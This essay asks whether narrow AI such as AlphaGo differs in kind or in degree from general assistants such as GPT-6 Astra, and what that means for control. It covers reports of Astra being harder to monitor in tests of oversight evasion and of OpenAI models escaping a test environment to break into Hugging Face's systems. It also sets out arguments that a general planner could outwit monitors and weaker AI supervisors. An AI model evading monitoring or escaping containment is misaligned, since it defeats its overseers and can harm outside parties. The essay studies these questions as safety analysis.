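# Narrow AI and general assistants: a difference in kind or in degree, and what it means for control

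## The question and the terms it uses

AlphaGo is a computer program, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It can only play Go. Its input is a position on a 19-by-19 board and its output is a move, so a user cannot even ask it to play chess.

GPT-6 Astra is an AI assistant that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. A user types or speaks a request, and Astra tries to carry it out, if necessary by operating the user's computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, listed some of the jobs OpenAI advertised: laying out a printed circuit board, building a city scene in a game engine, animating a car's transmission, and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. In one demonstration, Astra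 formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

AlphaGo is a standard example of narrow AI, and Astra is a general assistant. Researchers disagree about whether the two differ in kind, with a threshold between them, or only in degree, as two points on a continuous range. Much of the interest in the question comes from a worry about control. People kept AlphaGo under control with little effort, and it is unclear how much of that experience applies to Astra and its successors.

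### Generality, capability and autonomy

Narrow AI means a system whose designers fix its task or domain when they build it. A general assistant accepts tasks from many domains as instructions when someone uses it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test of narrowness: if the context or task changes a little, a narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it before it performs as well as it did. For example, engineers would have to modify AlphaGo for a 13-by-13 board, whereas a user of Astra would reword the request to handle a changed task.

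People often confuse generality with capability and autonomy. Researchers at Google DeepMind separated the three in a 2023 framework called "Levels of AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces the framework's wording. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set standard. Capability, which the framework calls performance, is how well the system does a given task compared with people. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. The framework grades autonomy on a separate scale, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, so a system can count as general without being autonomous.

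All eight combinations of the three properties exist. In the table below, "low" and "high" capability are relative to a skilled person doing the same work.

| Generality | Capability | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Low | Low | A beginner's chess program that suggests moves to a player |
| Narrow | Low | High | An early robot vacuum cleaner that wanders a room by itself |
| Narrow | High | Low | A top chess engine that a player consults when analysing a game |
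| Narrow | High | High | A Waymo driverless taxi |
| General | Low | Low | ChatGPT in late 2022, answering one message at a time |
| General | Low | High | AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop towards a goal and often got stuck |
| General | High | Low | GPT-6 Astra in a chat window, with no access to other software |
| General | High | High | GPT-6 Astra operating a computer to finish a job that a user has handed over |

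The last two rows contain the same model, and its autonomy depends on how people set it up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make the general point in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that tools, memory and deployment method can change a system's profile a great deal while the underlying model stays the same. They also scored some real systems from 0 to 5 on each property. A Waymo car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The more general system was much less autonomous, so a warning about "general AI" that is really about unsupervised action should apply to the car before ChatGPT-3.5.

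Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a matter of degree, which seems hard to dispute if generality means the number of tasks a system can do. But narrow and general systems could still differ in kind, because a system's range of tasks could widen gradually while its internal mechanisms changed abruptly. Discussing that possibility requires a few facts about how those mechanisms form.

### How engineers make these systems

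Both AlphaGo and Astra rest on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Engineers choose the arrangement, but the weights start out random, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts them using examples. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown, more than designed". Because training sets the weights, nobody can simply read off from them how a trained network does what it does.

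The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training examples. Training consists of nudging every weight in the direction that makes this number smaller, over and over. A language model, the kind of network inside an assistant, assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) that might come next in a text. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, the loss on that word is −ln *p*, and the training loss is the average over all the words:

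L = −(1/N) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where N is the number of words.

A model that gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 on that word. The loss is about 0.69 at a probability of one half and zero at a probability of one.

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to make this prediction from an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and helps turn the text predictor into an assistant.

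In reinforcement learning, the trainers don't need to supply a correct answer. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. In Go, the reward can simply be for winning. For an assistant, it might depend on whether its code passes tests or whether a human judge prefers one reply to another.

The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples come from, and how often each kind appears. Networks tend to do best on inputs that resemble those examples, and their behavior on inputs unlike the examples is much harder to predict. This matters more for an assistant than for a narrow system, because an assistant's users can ask for anything.

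At this level of description, the two systems have a similar history. AlphaGo's networks first learned to imitate the games of strong human players, then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against versions of themselves. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. (AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before each move, using a procedure its engineers wrote by hand.) So the most obvious differences are the size of the networks and the variety of the data and tasks, both of which are differences of degree. This is only weak evidence that the systems themselves differ in degree rather than in kind, because the same training procedure can produce quite different mechanisms when the data become varied enough, just as a pupil with ten sums to learn may memorise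 the answers while a pupil with ten thousand has reason to learn arithmetic.

### What "a difference in kind" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings in this debate, and arguments often slide from one to another.

A difference in kind can mean an internal threshold, which is a qualitative change in how a system works. Suppose a small network is learning to add. Early in training, its weights might amount to a lookup table of memorised sums, and later they might carry out addition as a procedure. If the testers use only sums from the training set, both versions answer correctly and the score stays the same. The network has changed internally without a visible jump in ability or any loss of control, though testing it on larger numbers would reveal the change.

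It can also mean a capability jump, a sudden rise in what people can observe a system doing. Such a jump can happen without any internal change, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This test puts an AI system in a game-like environment it has never met, without instructions, and the system has to work out both the rules and the aim. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard procedure, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

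A model with notes is arguably a different system from a model without them. If so, the threshold lies in the equipment, which engineers can see and remove. The higher score also did not put anyone's control at risk, because the environments are closed games.

The remaining meaning is a point beyond which known methods of control stop working. For example, a company's staff might read every action an assistant proposes before it goes ahead, and be able to review five hundred a day. The assistant gets a few per cent faster each month. Nothing inside it changes in kind and its abilities never leap, but eventually it proposes more than five hundred actions a day, and the staff begin to approve some of them unread.

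Something similar may be happening with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fried reported that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and had called the decline serious. The company added that Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. The method has weakened but not yet failed, and it could fail gradually.

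Others place the dividing line at generality itself. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, from 2023, the philosopher Forrest Landry argues that nobody can reliably predict or constrain a general system, even in principle. This claim about control would need its own support even if everyone agreed that general systems work differently inside.

The most worrying accounts combine all three meanings. In them, an internal threshold causes a jump in capability that the available controls can't contain. But crossing a threshold may not cause a jump, and even a sudden jump may leave a system as easy to control as before. Go programs went from beating their first professional to beating Lee Sedol in about five months, and AlphaGo was no harder to switch off at the end of that period than at the start.

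### Control structures, and why the answer matters

A control structure is the set of software limits, human roles, organisations and laws that an AI system operates within. AlphaGo's was simple. The software could output only legal Go moves, and people started and ended each match.

The structure of controls around Astra has many more parts. OpenAI restricts the model's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities to a small group of vetted users. Astra is also the first OpenAI model rated "critical" for such abilities under the company's internal safety rules, and OpenAI delayed the release for extra testing once it saw that the model might receive this rating. Legal controls are weaker. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, describes the US government's review before release as voluntary and notes that Europe has no check before release.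 Some researchers would rely on structure for most of a system's safety, as in Eric Drexler's proposal to divide work among many bounded services.

Whatever structure developers design, they learn from the systems they already have. If the change from narrow to general is gradual, those lessons also apply to more general systems. A fault that would be disastrous in a strong system should first appear in a milder form in a weaker one, where developers can test a fix before systems become more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On the gradual view, this was a harmful but useful warning. OpenAI says it took particular care to train Astra to stay within what the user intended.

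If the change is sharp, the lessons may not carry over. Developers would have tested every remedy on systems below the threshold, and success there might be weak evidence about systems above it. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, among others, argues that general intelligence has such a threshold.

Current practice relies on the gradual view. Astra is the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising training, which makes sense only if one generation of models can judge the next. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that he expects progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from now on. That also assumes that controls can catch up one release at a time. Even if change is gradual, this plan can fail if change comes too fast for people to apply the lessons that carry over from earlier models.

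### Where things stand in late 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Despite his announcement, Brockman does not appear to believe that AGI arrives at a definite point. At the same briefing he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks progress looks like a smooth exponential from a distance and like a series of paradigm shifts from close up. Altman prefers to speak of a "continuous ramp", as Information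 Age reported.

The term AGI is fuzzy partly because of how it is defined. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which combines autonomy, capability and generality. A system can improve in one of these without improving in another, so people who focus on different parts of the definition will disagree about whether AGI is here.

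Outside evaluators were cautious too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, though its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model "a meaningful step change" in performance, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark and cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category of intelligence. Her objection is compatible with Kamradt's remark, which describes a jump in capability without claiming that something deeper has changed. Evidence for an internal threshold would have to come from something other than benchmark scores.

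## The argument for a sharp threshold

If benchmark scores cannot reveal an internal threshold, a case for one has to start from theory. Thane Ruthenis made such a case in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), published on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. The essay argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system that has it works differently inside. Ruthenis attributes the essay's pessimism about control to this one belief. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shares that pessimism, but the researcher Paul Christiano does not.

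### From universal computers to general minds

The argument begins with universality, a property that a machine either has or lacks. A machine is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A vending machine is not universal because it has a fixed number of internal states. Those are enough to keep track of the coins for one drink, but not to check that every opening bracket is closed in a text of any length, because a long enough text could require counting more brackets than the machine has states for. A laptop would be universal if its memory could grow without limit. Machines of intermediate power exist, but they are not universal, because there are still some computations they cannot carry out.

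So an important ability can be all-or-nothing. Ruthenis adds, by analogy with probability theory, that there may be only one way to have such an ability. Any reasoner who meets a few modest consistency requirements must follow the ordinary rules of probability, and perhaps the world similarly constrains general thinkers to a single design.

In this view, people are universal thinkers who can build a mental model of anything mathematics can describe. They can also bundle the parts of a complicated thing into a simpler thing with its own rules. A chess player bundles a run of moves into a strategy, and an economist bundles thousands of traders into a market. Any agent that acts in the world needs this ability, because the world is too big to model in full and the agent cannot know in advance which bundles will be useful next.

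The system also needs a planner, a part that works out what to do, and the planner must be able to use whatever model the system has just built. In the comments under the essay, Ruthenis illustrated this with noughts and crosses. Suppose a woman has completely forgotten the game. Someone tells her the rules and gives her an hour to think, with nobody to practise against, before she plays a machine that moves at random. She will soon see that the centre square is valuable, and she will beat the machine easily. According to Ruthenis, an animal has to learn about a new thing and what to do with it at the same time, as when it tastes an unfamiliar fruit. If it somehow acquired a model of a new game from a description, its planner could not use it.

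In this argument, general intelligence is a planner that can use any world model the system builds. Ruthenis expects the planner to be all-or-nothing because it depends on universal model-building, which is all-or-nothing. This is the weakest step in the argument. Running depends on being alive, which is all-or-nothing, yet people run at very different speeds. A planner might likewise accept every model but use most of them badly.

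Language models in 2023 seemed to have no such planner. Ruthenis pictured a model as a tree of learned routines with blanks. If a user gives the model a sum with a made-up variable name, "vulpnftj", the model still solves it, because training has produced a routine for sums with a blank where the name goes. Higher up the tree, a routine for equations has a blank for the type of equation, and a routine for mathematical reasoning has a blank for the branch of mathematics. With enough routines and blanks, the model can respond sensibly to almost any prompt, but it cannot add a routine to the tree, because only training does that.

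Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) from fluid intelligence (the ability to work out unfamiliar problems). Ruthenis credited language models with vast crystallised intelligence but no fluid intelligence, and gave less than a 2% chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had any fluid intelligence. Ruthenis conceded that enough accumulated knowledge and skill would eventually cover everything, but thought that building up that much would probably take a prohibitive amount of data and computing power.

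### Why the change might go unnoticed

Ruthenis does not expect a system's behaviour to change much as soon as it crosses the internal threshold. The new planner might start with little computing power, and the old routines might override it most of the time. Humans, after all, had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they founded any civilisation.

During this period, developers could study a general system while it was too weak to do much harm, but Ruthenis thinks they would probably waste the chance. The old routines would still produce almost all of the system's behavior, so a technique that shaped them would look successful, while one that shaped the planner would look pointless. The period might also be extremely short. Developers already train enormous models, and a planner that formed inside one could have far more computing power than it needed. It might go from weak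 to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run, an extreme version of the sudden learning that researchers have seen in small networks.

Once the planner dominated, methods that developers had tuned on earlier systems would fail, because those methods assume a fixed stock of routines and the system could now write its own. A program that detected deception by watching for the routines earlier models used would miss a new way of deceiving. If developers removed a dangerous skill, the system would work it out again. A model that had learned to reject plans that would hurt people would have learned to recognise harm in familiar forms, and might miss it in a plan based on new concepts. Weaker AI systems could not supervise the new one, because any supervisor simple enough for people to trust would be below the threshold and unable to keep up.

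Ruthenis argues that developers could not avoid this problem by building a brilliant specialist. On this view, a system that can invent a new field of mathematics already has the machinery to invent deception, so nobody can confine general intelligence to mathematics.

These predictions hold only if there is a threshold and the planner takes over quickly. They apply best to controls that depend on how the system thinks. They apply less well to cutting a model off from the internet, which does not depend on the model having a fixed stock of routines, although a cleverer model may find more ways around the barrier.

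### A very low bar

The most damaging reply came from a commenter, cfoster0, who accepted that universality is all-or-nothing but pointed out that very simple systems have it. Rule 110 is a row of black or white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. It is universal, and so is a computer with a single type of instruction. General-purpose computers passed this threshold decades ago, and programmers have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways, but no great leap followed. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings. Nobody can run AIXI itself, because it would need unlimited computing power, and the cut-down versions have not brought the improvement one might expect from such a general planner.

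A short program could read the rules of a game in some fixed notation, search every possible continuation and choose the best move. It would pass Ruthenis's test on noughts and crosses without any practice, because only 255,168 games are possible. The program would be just as general if given the rules of chess, but it would be useless, because chess has something like 10¹²⁰ possible games and the search would never finish. A person differs from the program mainly in needing far less computation to find a good move, which is a difference in degree.

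Ruthenis replied that the general planner is useful only when it has a rich world model and a large stock of routines to work with. If a simple general method worked without them, programmers would have found it last century and would now use it for everything. In response, cfoster0 argued that a low threshold does not make results easy to get. Almost any computer can run a good chess program, but somebody still has to find the program. Most of the progress since the first computers has come from better content, such as more useful concepts and rules of thumb, and content builds up gradually.

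The original claim is hard to defend in full after this exchange. If generality means being able to handle any model given unlimited time and memory, it is binary, but old computers have it. Old computers lack generality if it means handling new models well enough to be useful with the resources available, but then there is no obvious reason for it to be binary.

### Degrees of reasoning and steep curves

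Other commenters suspected that language models had some fluid intelligence. One predicted that a good test would find a modest amount in 2023 models, and that it would grow more or less continuously. A language model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which looks like at least a weak form of fluid intelligence. Astra's partial score on ARC-AGI-3, under the standard procedure, also suggests that a system can have this ability in part.

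A partial score does not rule out a sharp threshold, because general minds can differ in other ways. Ruthenis allows that they vary in computing power and in how much influence the planner has over the rest of the mind, so two systems with the same planner could get very different scores. But this defence makes the threshold almost impossible to detect from behaviour, as Ruthenis admits, and so almost impossible to refute with behavioural tests.

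Another commenter agreed that universality is binary but argued that little depends on it. A system would become universal when several gradually improving skills added up to enough, so its abilities need not jump at that point, and developers could keep learning from their mistakes until then. Ruthenis expected a new feedback loop to start there, in which the system invents concepts and uses them to invent more. The commenter saw no reason for this loop to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping researchers build better AI. Ruthenis replied that thinking is faster than experimenting. AI can predict how proteins fold better than any method people devised by hand, which suggests that existing data already contain the answers to many open scientific questions, and a system that could reason its way to those answers would not have to wait for laboratory experiments. That may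 hold for some sciences, but the system would still have to wait for experiments where existing data do not settle the question.

Steep growth does not need a binary property either, as a further comment showed with a geometric series. Suppose that each useful idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, with *r* somewhere between zero and one. A single idea then produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

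ideas, counting itself. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 2.5 when it is 0.6, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Raising *r* by a tenth therefore adds half an idea at the lower end and five ideas at the upper end. Someone who saw only the totals might suspect that the system at 0.9 had acquired a new faculty, when it merely has slightly more of what the system at 0.8 has.

At *r* = 1 the sum grows without limit, so the series does have a threshold of a kind. In their written debate about the pace of AI, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed over how much warning such a threshold would give. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to arrive before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where *r* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At 0.999, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total before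 the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction grows to about 22,000 times its initial strength after 10,000 generations.

However, there are warning signs before a reactor reaches the threshold. One neutron leads to ten in total when *r* is 0.9 and to a hundred when it is 0.99. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team used this increase to predict when the first reactor, in Chicago, would sustain a chain reaction. People can manage a threshold like this if they know what to measure and *r* does not jump from 0.9 to 1.1 in one step. Researchers have no agreed way to measure *r* for AI.

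### Whether people have the property

Critics also questioned Ruthenis's use of humans as an example. If people are generally intelligent, then general intelligence alone does not enable anyone to take over the world, and one commenter argued that the jump in AI might well end at or below human level, where developers could still study and correct the system. If they are not, there is no known example of general intelligence. Ruthenis answered that nearly everyone has it, and that people achieve no more because their brains are small and they cannot rewrite their own instincts. There is no particular reason for an AI to stop at the same limits.

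As evidence, Ruthenis pointed out that people have never met anything they could not model. Biologists do not, for example, see octopuses succeed with plans that no human can understand. But a mind with limited concepts might not notice things it had no concepts for. Much human understanding is also recent. cfoster0 argued that humans once found the world as baffling as any other species did, and came to understand it as language let them pool what they learned over many generations.

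The essay allows people to use pen and paper for systems too complicated to hold in mind. If that is fair, a language model should be allowed to keep notes too, and it becomes harder to say which systems lack the property. One reader described alternating between doubting that humans have general intelligence and believing that most animals and language models do.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A large part of Yudkowsky's case for sudden change is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which are close relatives. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of human impact on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains can also do nuclear physics. Since evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, he concludes that a small change in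 a mind's design can open up many domains at once.

Brain measurements support the idea that the change was small. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported that it contains about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. Cell counts cannot rule out important changes in wiring, but they suggest an enlarged version of an old design. That makes a capability jump more plausible, since AI developers often make their systems more than four times larger. It also weakens the case for an internal threshold. If a human brain is mostly a bigger ape brain, human achievements may come from more of the same machinery rather than from a special planner.

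Christiano thinks the human case is a poor guide to AI because evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. His 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Yudkowsky debated, argues that a chimpanzee's success has little to do with designing tools or doing science. Evolution does not favor a skill for what a species might do with it many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. But AI developers constantly look for such changes because they want useful systems. They should find each one earlier, while the rest of the system is still weak, which should make progress smoother.

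This is still a forecast of very fast change by ordinary standards. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and both would be unprecedented.

Yudkowsky found it plausible that the first general AI systems would be weaker than people, but he did not think they would stay weak for long, because developers could soon give a promising system a hundred times as much computing power. Such a system might also start with skills that no early human had, such as writing code. He objected that Christiano had shown only that engineering differs from evolution, not what the curve for engineering looks like. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to Yudkowsky's own curve.

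Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thought the crucial human advantage was cultural skill, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, and asked why other animals have so little of it. He gave a rough probability of 45% to Christiano's view that evolution never selected for it directly, 40% to the view that culture is not very useful to animals with weaker minds, and 15% to the view that it is too complicated for them to acquire. If either of the last two is correct, an AI system might also improve abruptly once its other skills reached the right level.

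The idea that culture is of little use to weaker minds draws on Lewis and Laland's research on how accurately learners copy one another. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, the skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) individuals, counting the first, before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals when *p* is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95, so a species that makes this small improvement in copying keeps each discovery for twice as long and has twice as long to improve it. Human culture could have started growing rapidly in this way without any new mental mechanism.

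Ngo also doubted that developers would pursue every simple and powerful improvement as it became available, giving this a 30% chance. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical book about them. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes leading to culture almost certainly existed, because humans evolved from apes, and that the important uncertainty is whether AI developers will overlook the equivalent changes.

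In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed whether AI would have a threshold like the one culture gave humans. Ngo thought it would not, because the first humans had no older intelligent species to teach them. If they had, they would have picked up its culture gradually. AI systems can learn from humans. People can also do whatever the systems cannot. An AI that writes code but cannot test it is still useful to a programmer who can, so each improvement adds to what the two achieve together.

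Yudkowsky replied that complicated histories tend to contain odd thresholds, and that the history of AI looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet. AI systems also have advantages that brains lack, such as the ability to run on more and more hardware. He accepted that people would fill the gaps, but concluded that companies would make comfortable profits by combining human workers with limited AI while the economy carried on much as before. The great change would come when AI could do without the humans.

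Ngo's argument is convincing about the effects of AI as long as people still have something to contribute. It is less relevant to what happens inside the systems. Human help could even hide an internal threshold, because users would have been making up for the missing ability before the system gained it.

The comparison with evolution has a further problem. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the version in which evolution built a learner that then improved much faster than evolution could improve it, and training will do the same inside a neural network. Before language, most of what an animal learned died with it because others copied little of it. Humans advanced so quickly partly because speech and writing removed this obstacle. AI systems never faced it, since their weights preserve what they learn in training and developers can copy the weights exactly.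 The human case is decent evidence that a small change can have enormous effects, but gives little reason to expect the same change in AI.

### The mathematics of 2026

Ruthenis's 2023 description of language models can be checked against what later models did. Ruthenis wrote that the models' ideas were variations on what people had already written, were less creative than an average person's, and included no scientific breakthroughs. In Ruthenis's view, a model could solve a new problem if the answer lay between things it already knew, but it could not invent a concept, use that concept to invent another, and keep going into unfamiliar territory.

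Mathematics is an awkward test of this argument. Two years earlier, Ngo had predicted that it would be like Go, which AI plays superbly with fairly shallow thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. If they were right, an AI could do outstanding mathematics without the general planner that Ruthenis describes.

In December 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, the model used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual methods. Ruthenis had already allowed for discoveries like this, because a language model has learned from almost every field and can connect two distant ideas when no single person happens to know both.

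The results of autumn 2026 are harder to explain in this way. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) reported in November that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, recognised many of the ideas in the proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had toyed with these ideas but had never managed to put them together.

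On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent experts confirmed the proof a day later.

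It is not yet clear whether the proof contains new concepts. Keating's first impression was that it used something completely different from the familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA had said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas nobody had linked (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Ruthenis's picture allows for new connections. A firm answer may take time, since the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understands the proof yet (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

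The way Alpöge and Claude worked is better evidence. In the comments under the 2023 essay, Ruthenis had sketched a test for fluid intelligence. Developers would train a model on everything known up to a certain date, then guide it through later discoveries in some obscure branch of mathematics. Each step would be small, but together they would go so far that the model could complete them only by inventing concepts, keeping them in mind and reusing them.

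The work on the Riemann hypothesis resembled this test in many ways, and it would be a stretch to describe it as filling in the blanks of stored routines. It took about six weeks and produced 175,187 files of proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed arguments. For example, Claude suggested how long to make the proof's chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved.

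Still, the conditions were looser than in Ruthenis's test, which calls for an obscure field and a strict cut-off date. The Riemann hypothesis is among the most studied problems in mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, had also shown a rival 900-page draft to other mathematicians months before, and they are still checking it. If the draft is correct, existing mathematics was close enough to a proof for a person to find one. But nobody would call Masullo uncreative for that, and it would be odd to hold Claude to a stricter standard.

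So Ruthenis's claim that language models produce nothing truly new is false of 2026 models, whether or not it was true of GPT-4. There might still be a sharp threshold. In 2023 Ruthenis expected general intelligence to arrive within ten years, and gave about a 30% chance that existing training methods, with obvious adjustments, would find it.

### A threshold already crossed, or none

Models may have crossed the threshold between 2023 and 2026 without a visible jump. This would fit Ruthenis's expectation of a delay between the internal change and its effects, and the burst of mathematical results since September could be the first of those effects. According to Understanding AI, the Riemann proof alarmed Yudkowsky, who compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%.

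The difficulty with this reading is that the burst happened in mathematics, where conditions are unusually favourable. A computer can check a proof exactly, so a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts without a human judging them. Ruthenis expected general intelligence to bring new abilities in every field, and argued that nobody could confine it to one. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model might have it and still struggle to plan a wedding.

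The other possibility is that there is no threshold. GPT-4 would then have had a little of what Claude has much more of. GPT-5's use of borrowed techniques, the combination of familiar ideas by OpenAI's model in October and the Riemann proof in November would be points on one steep curve, like the totals of the geometric series as *r* approaches one. This explanation is simpler because it requires no undiscovered mechanism. But it rests on a handful of results from different models, and an internal threshold could produce the same sequence.

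The threshold could still lie ahead if Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis using only a very large stock of routines, but it would then matter much less. Ruthenis held that systems below the threshold would be useless for original intellectual work, and a system that can settle a 167-year-old problem is plainly useful for such work.

Evidence from 2026 also counts against the essay's claim that any system able to make discoveries threatens human survival. Claude made discoveries for six weeks while a mathematician directed the work. This does not guarantee that Claude will behave well on other tasks, and a more capable successor might be dangerous, but it means people can get original research from a system before they lose control of it.

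In December 2023 Ruthenis published a follow-up that argued the claim in its title, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. If there is no threshold, that claim was wrong. If models have since crossed one, the claim may have been right about GPT-4, and developers would now have a general system that is still weak enough to study, which Ruthenis expected them to miss. To make use of it, they would need to find the part that invents new routines and test their controls on that part.

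## How generality is measured

Whether AI progress looks like a steep curve or a step depends partly on the measure plotted. Generality is awkward to measure because it requires choosing both the tasks and how well a system must do them.

### Levels of generality

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and colleagues, has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework grades performance more finely. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework classes AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow, and the chatbots of 2024 as general but only Emerging.

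Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split because nobody can forecast a system's effects well without knowing how general it is. The table lists their six levels of generality, with the four systems they graded.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No task in any domain | |
| 1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
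| 2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | |
| 5 | Every mental task that people can do | |

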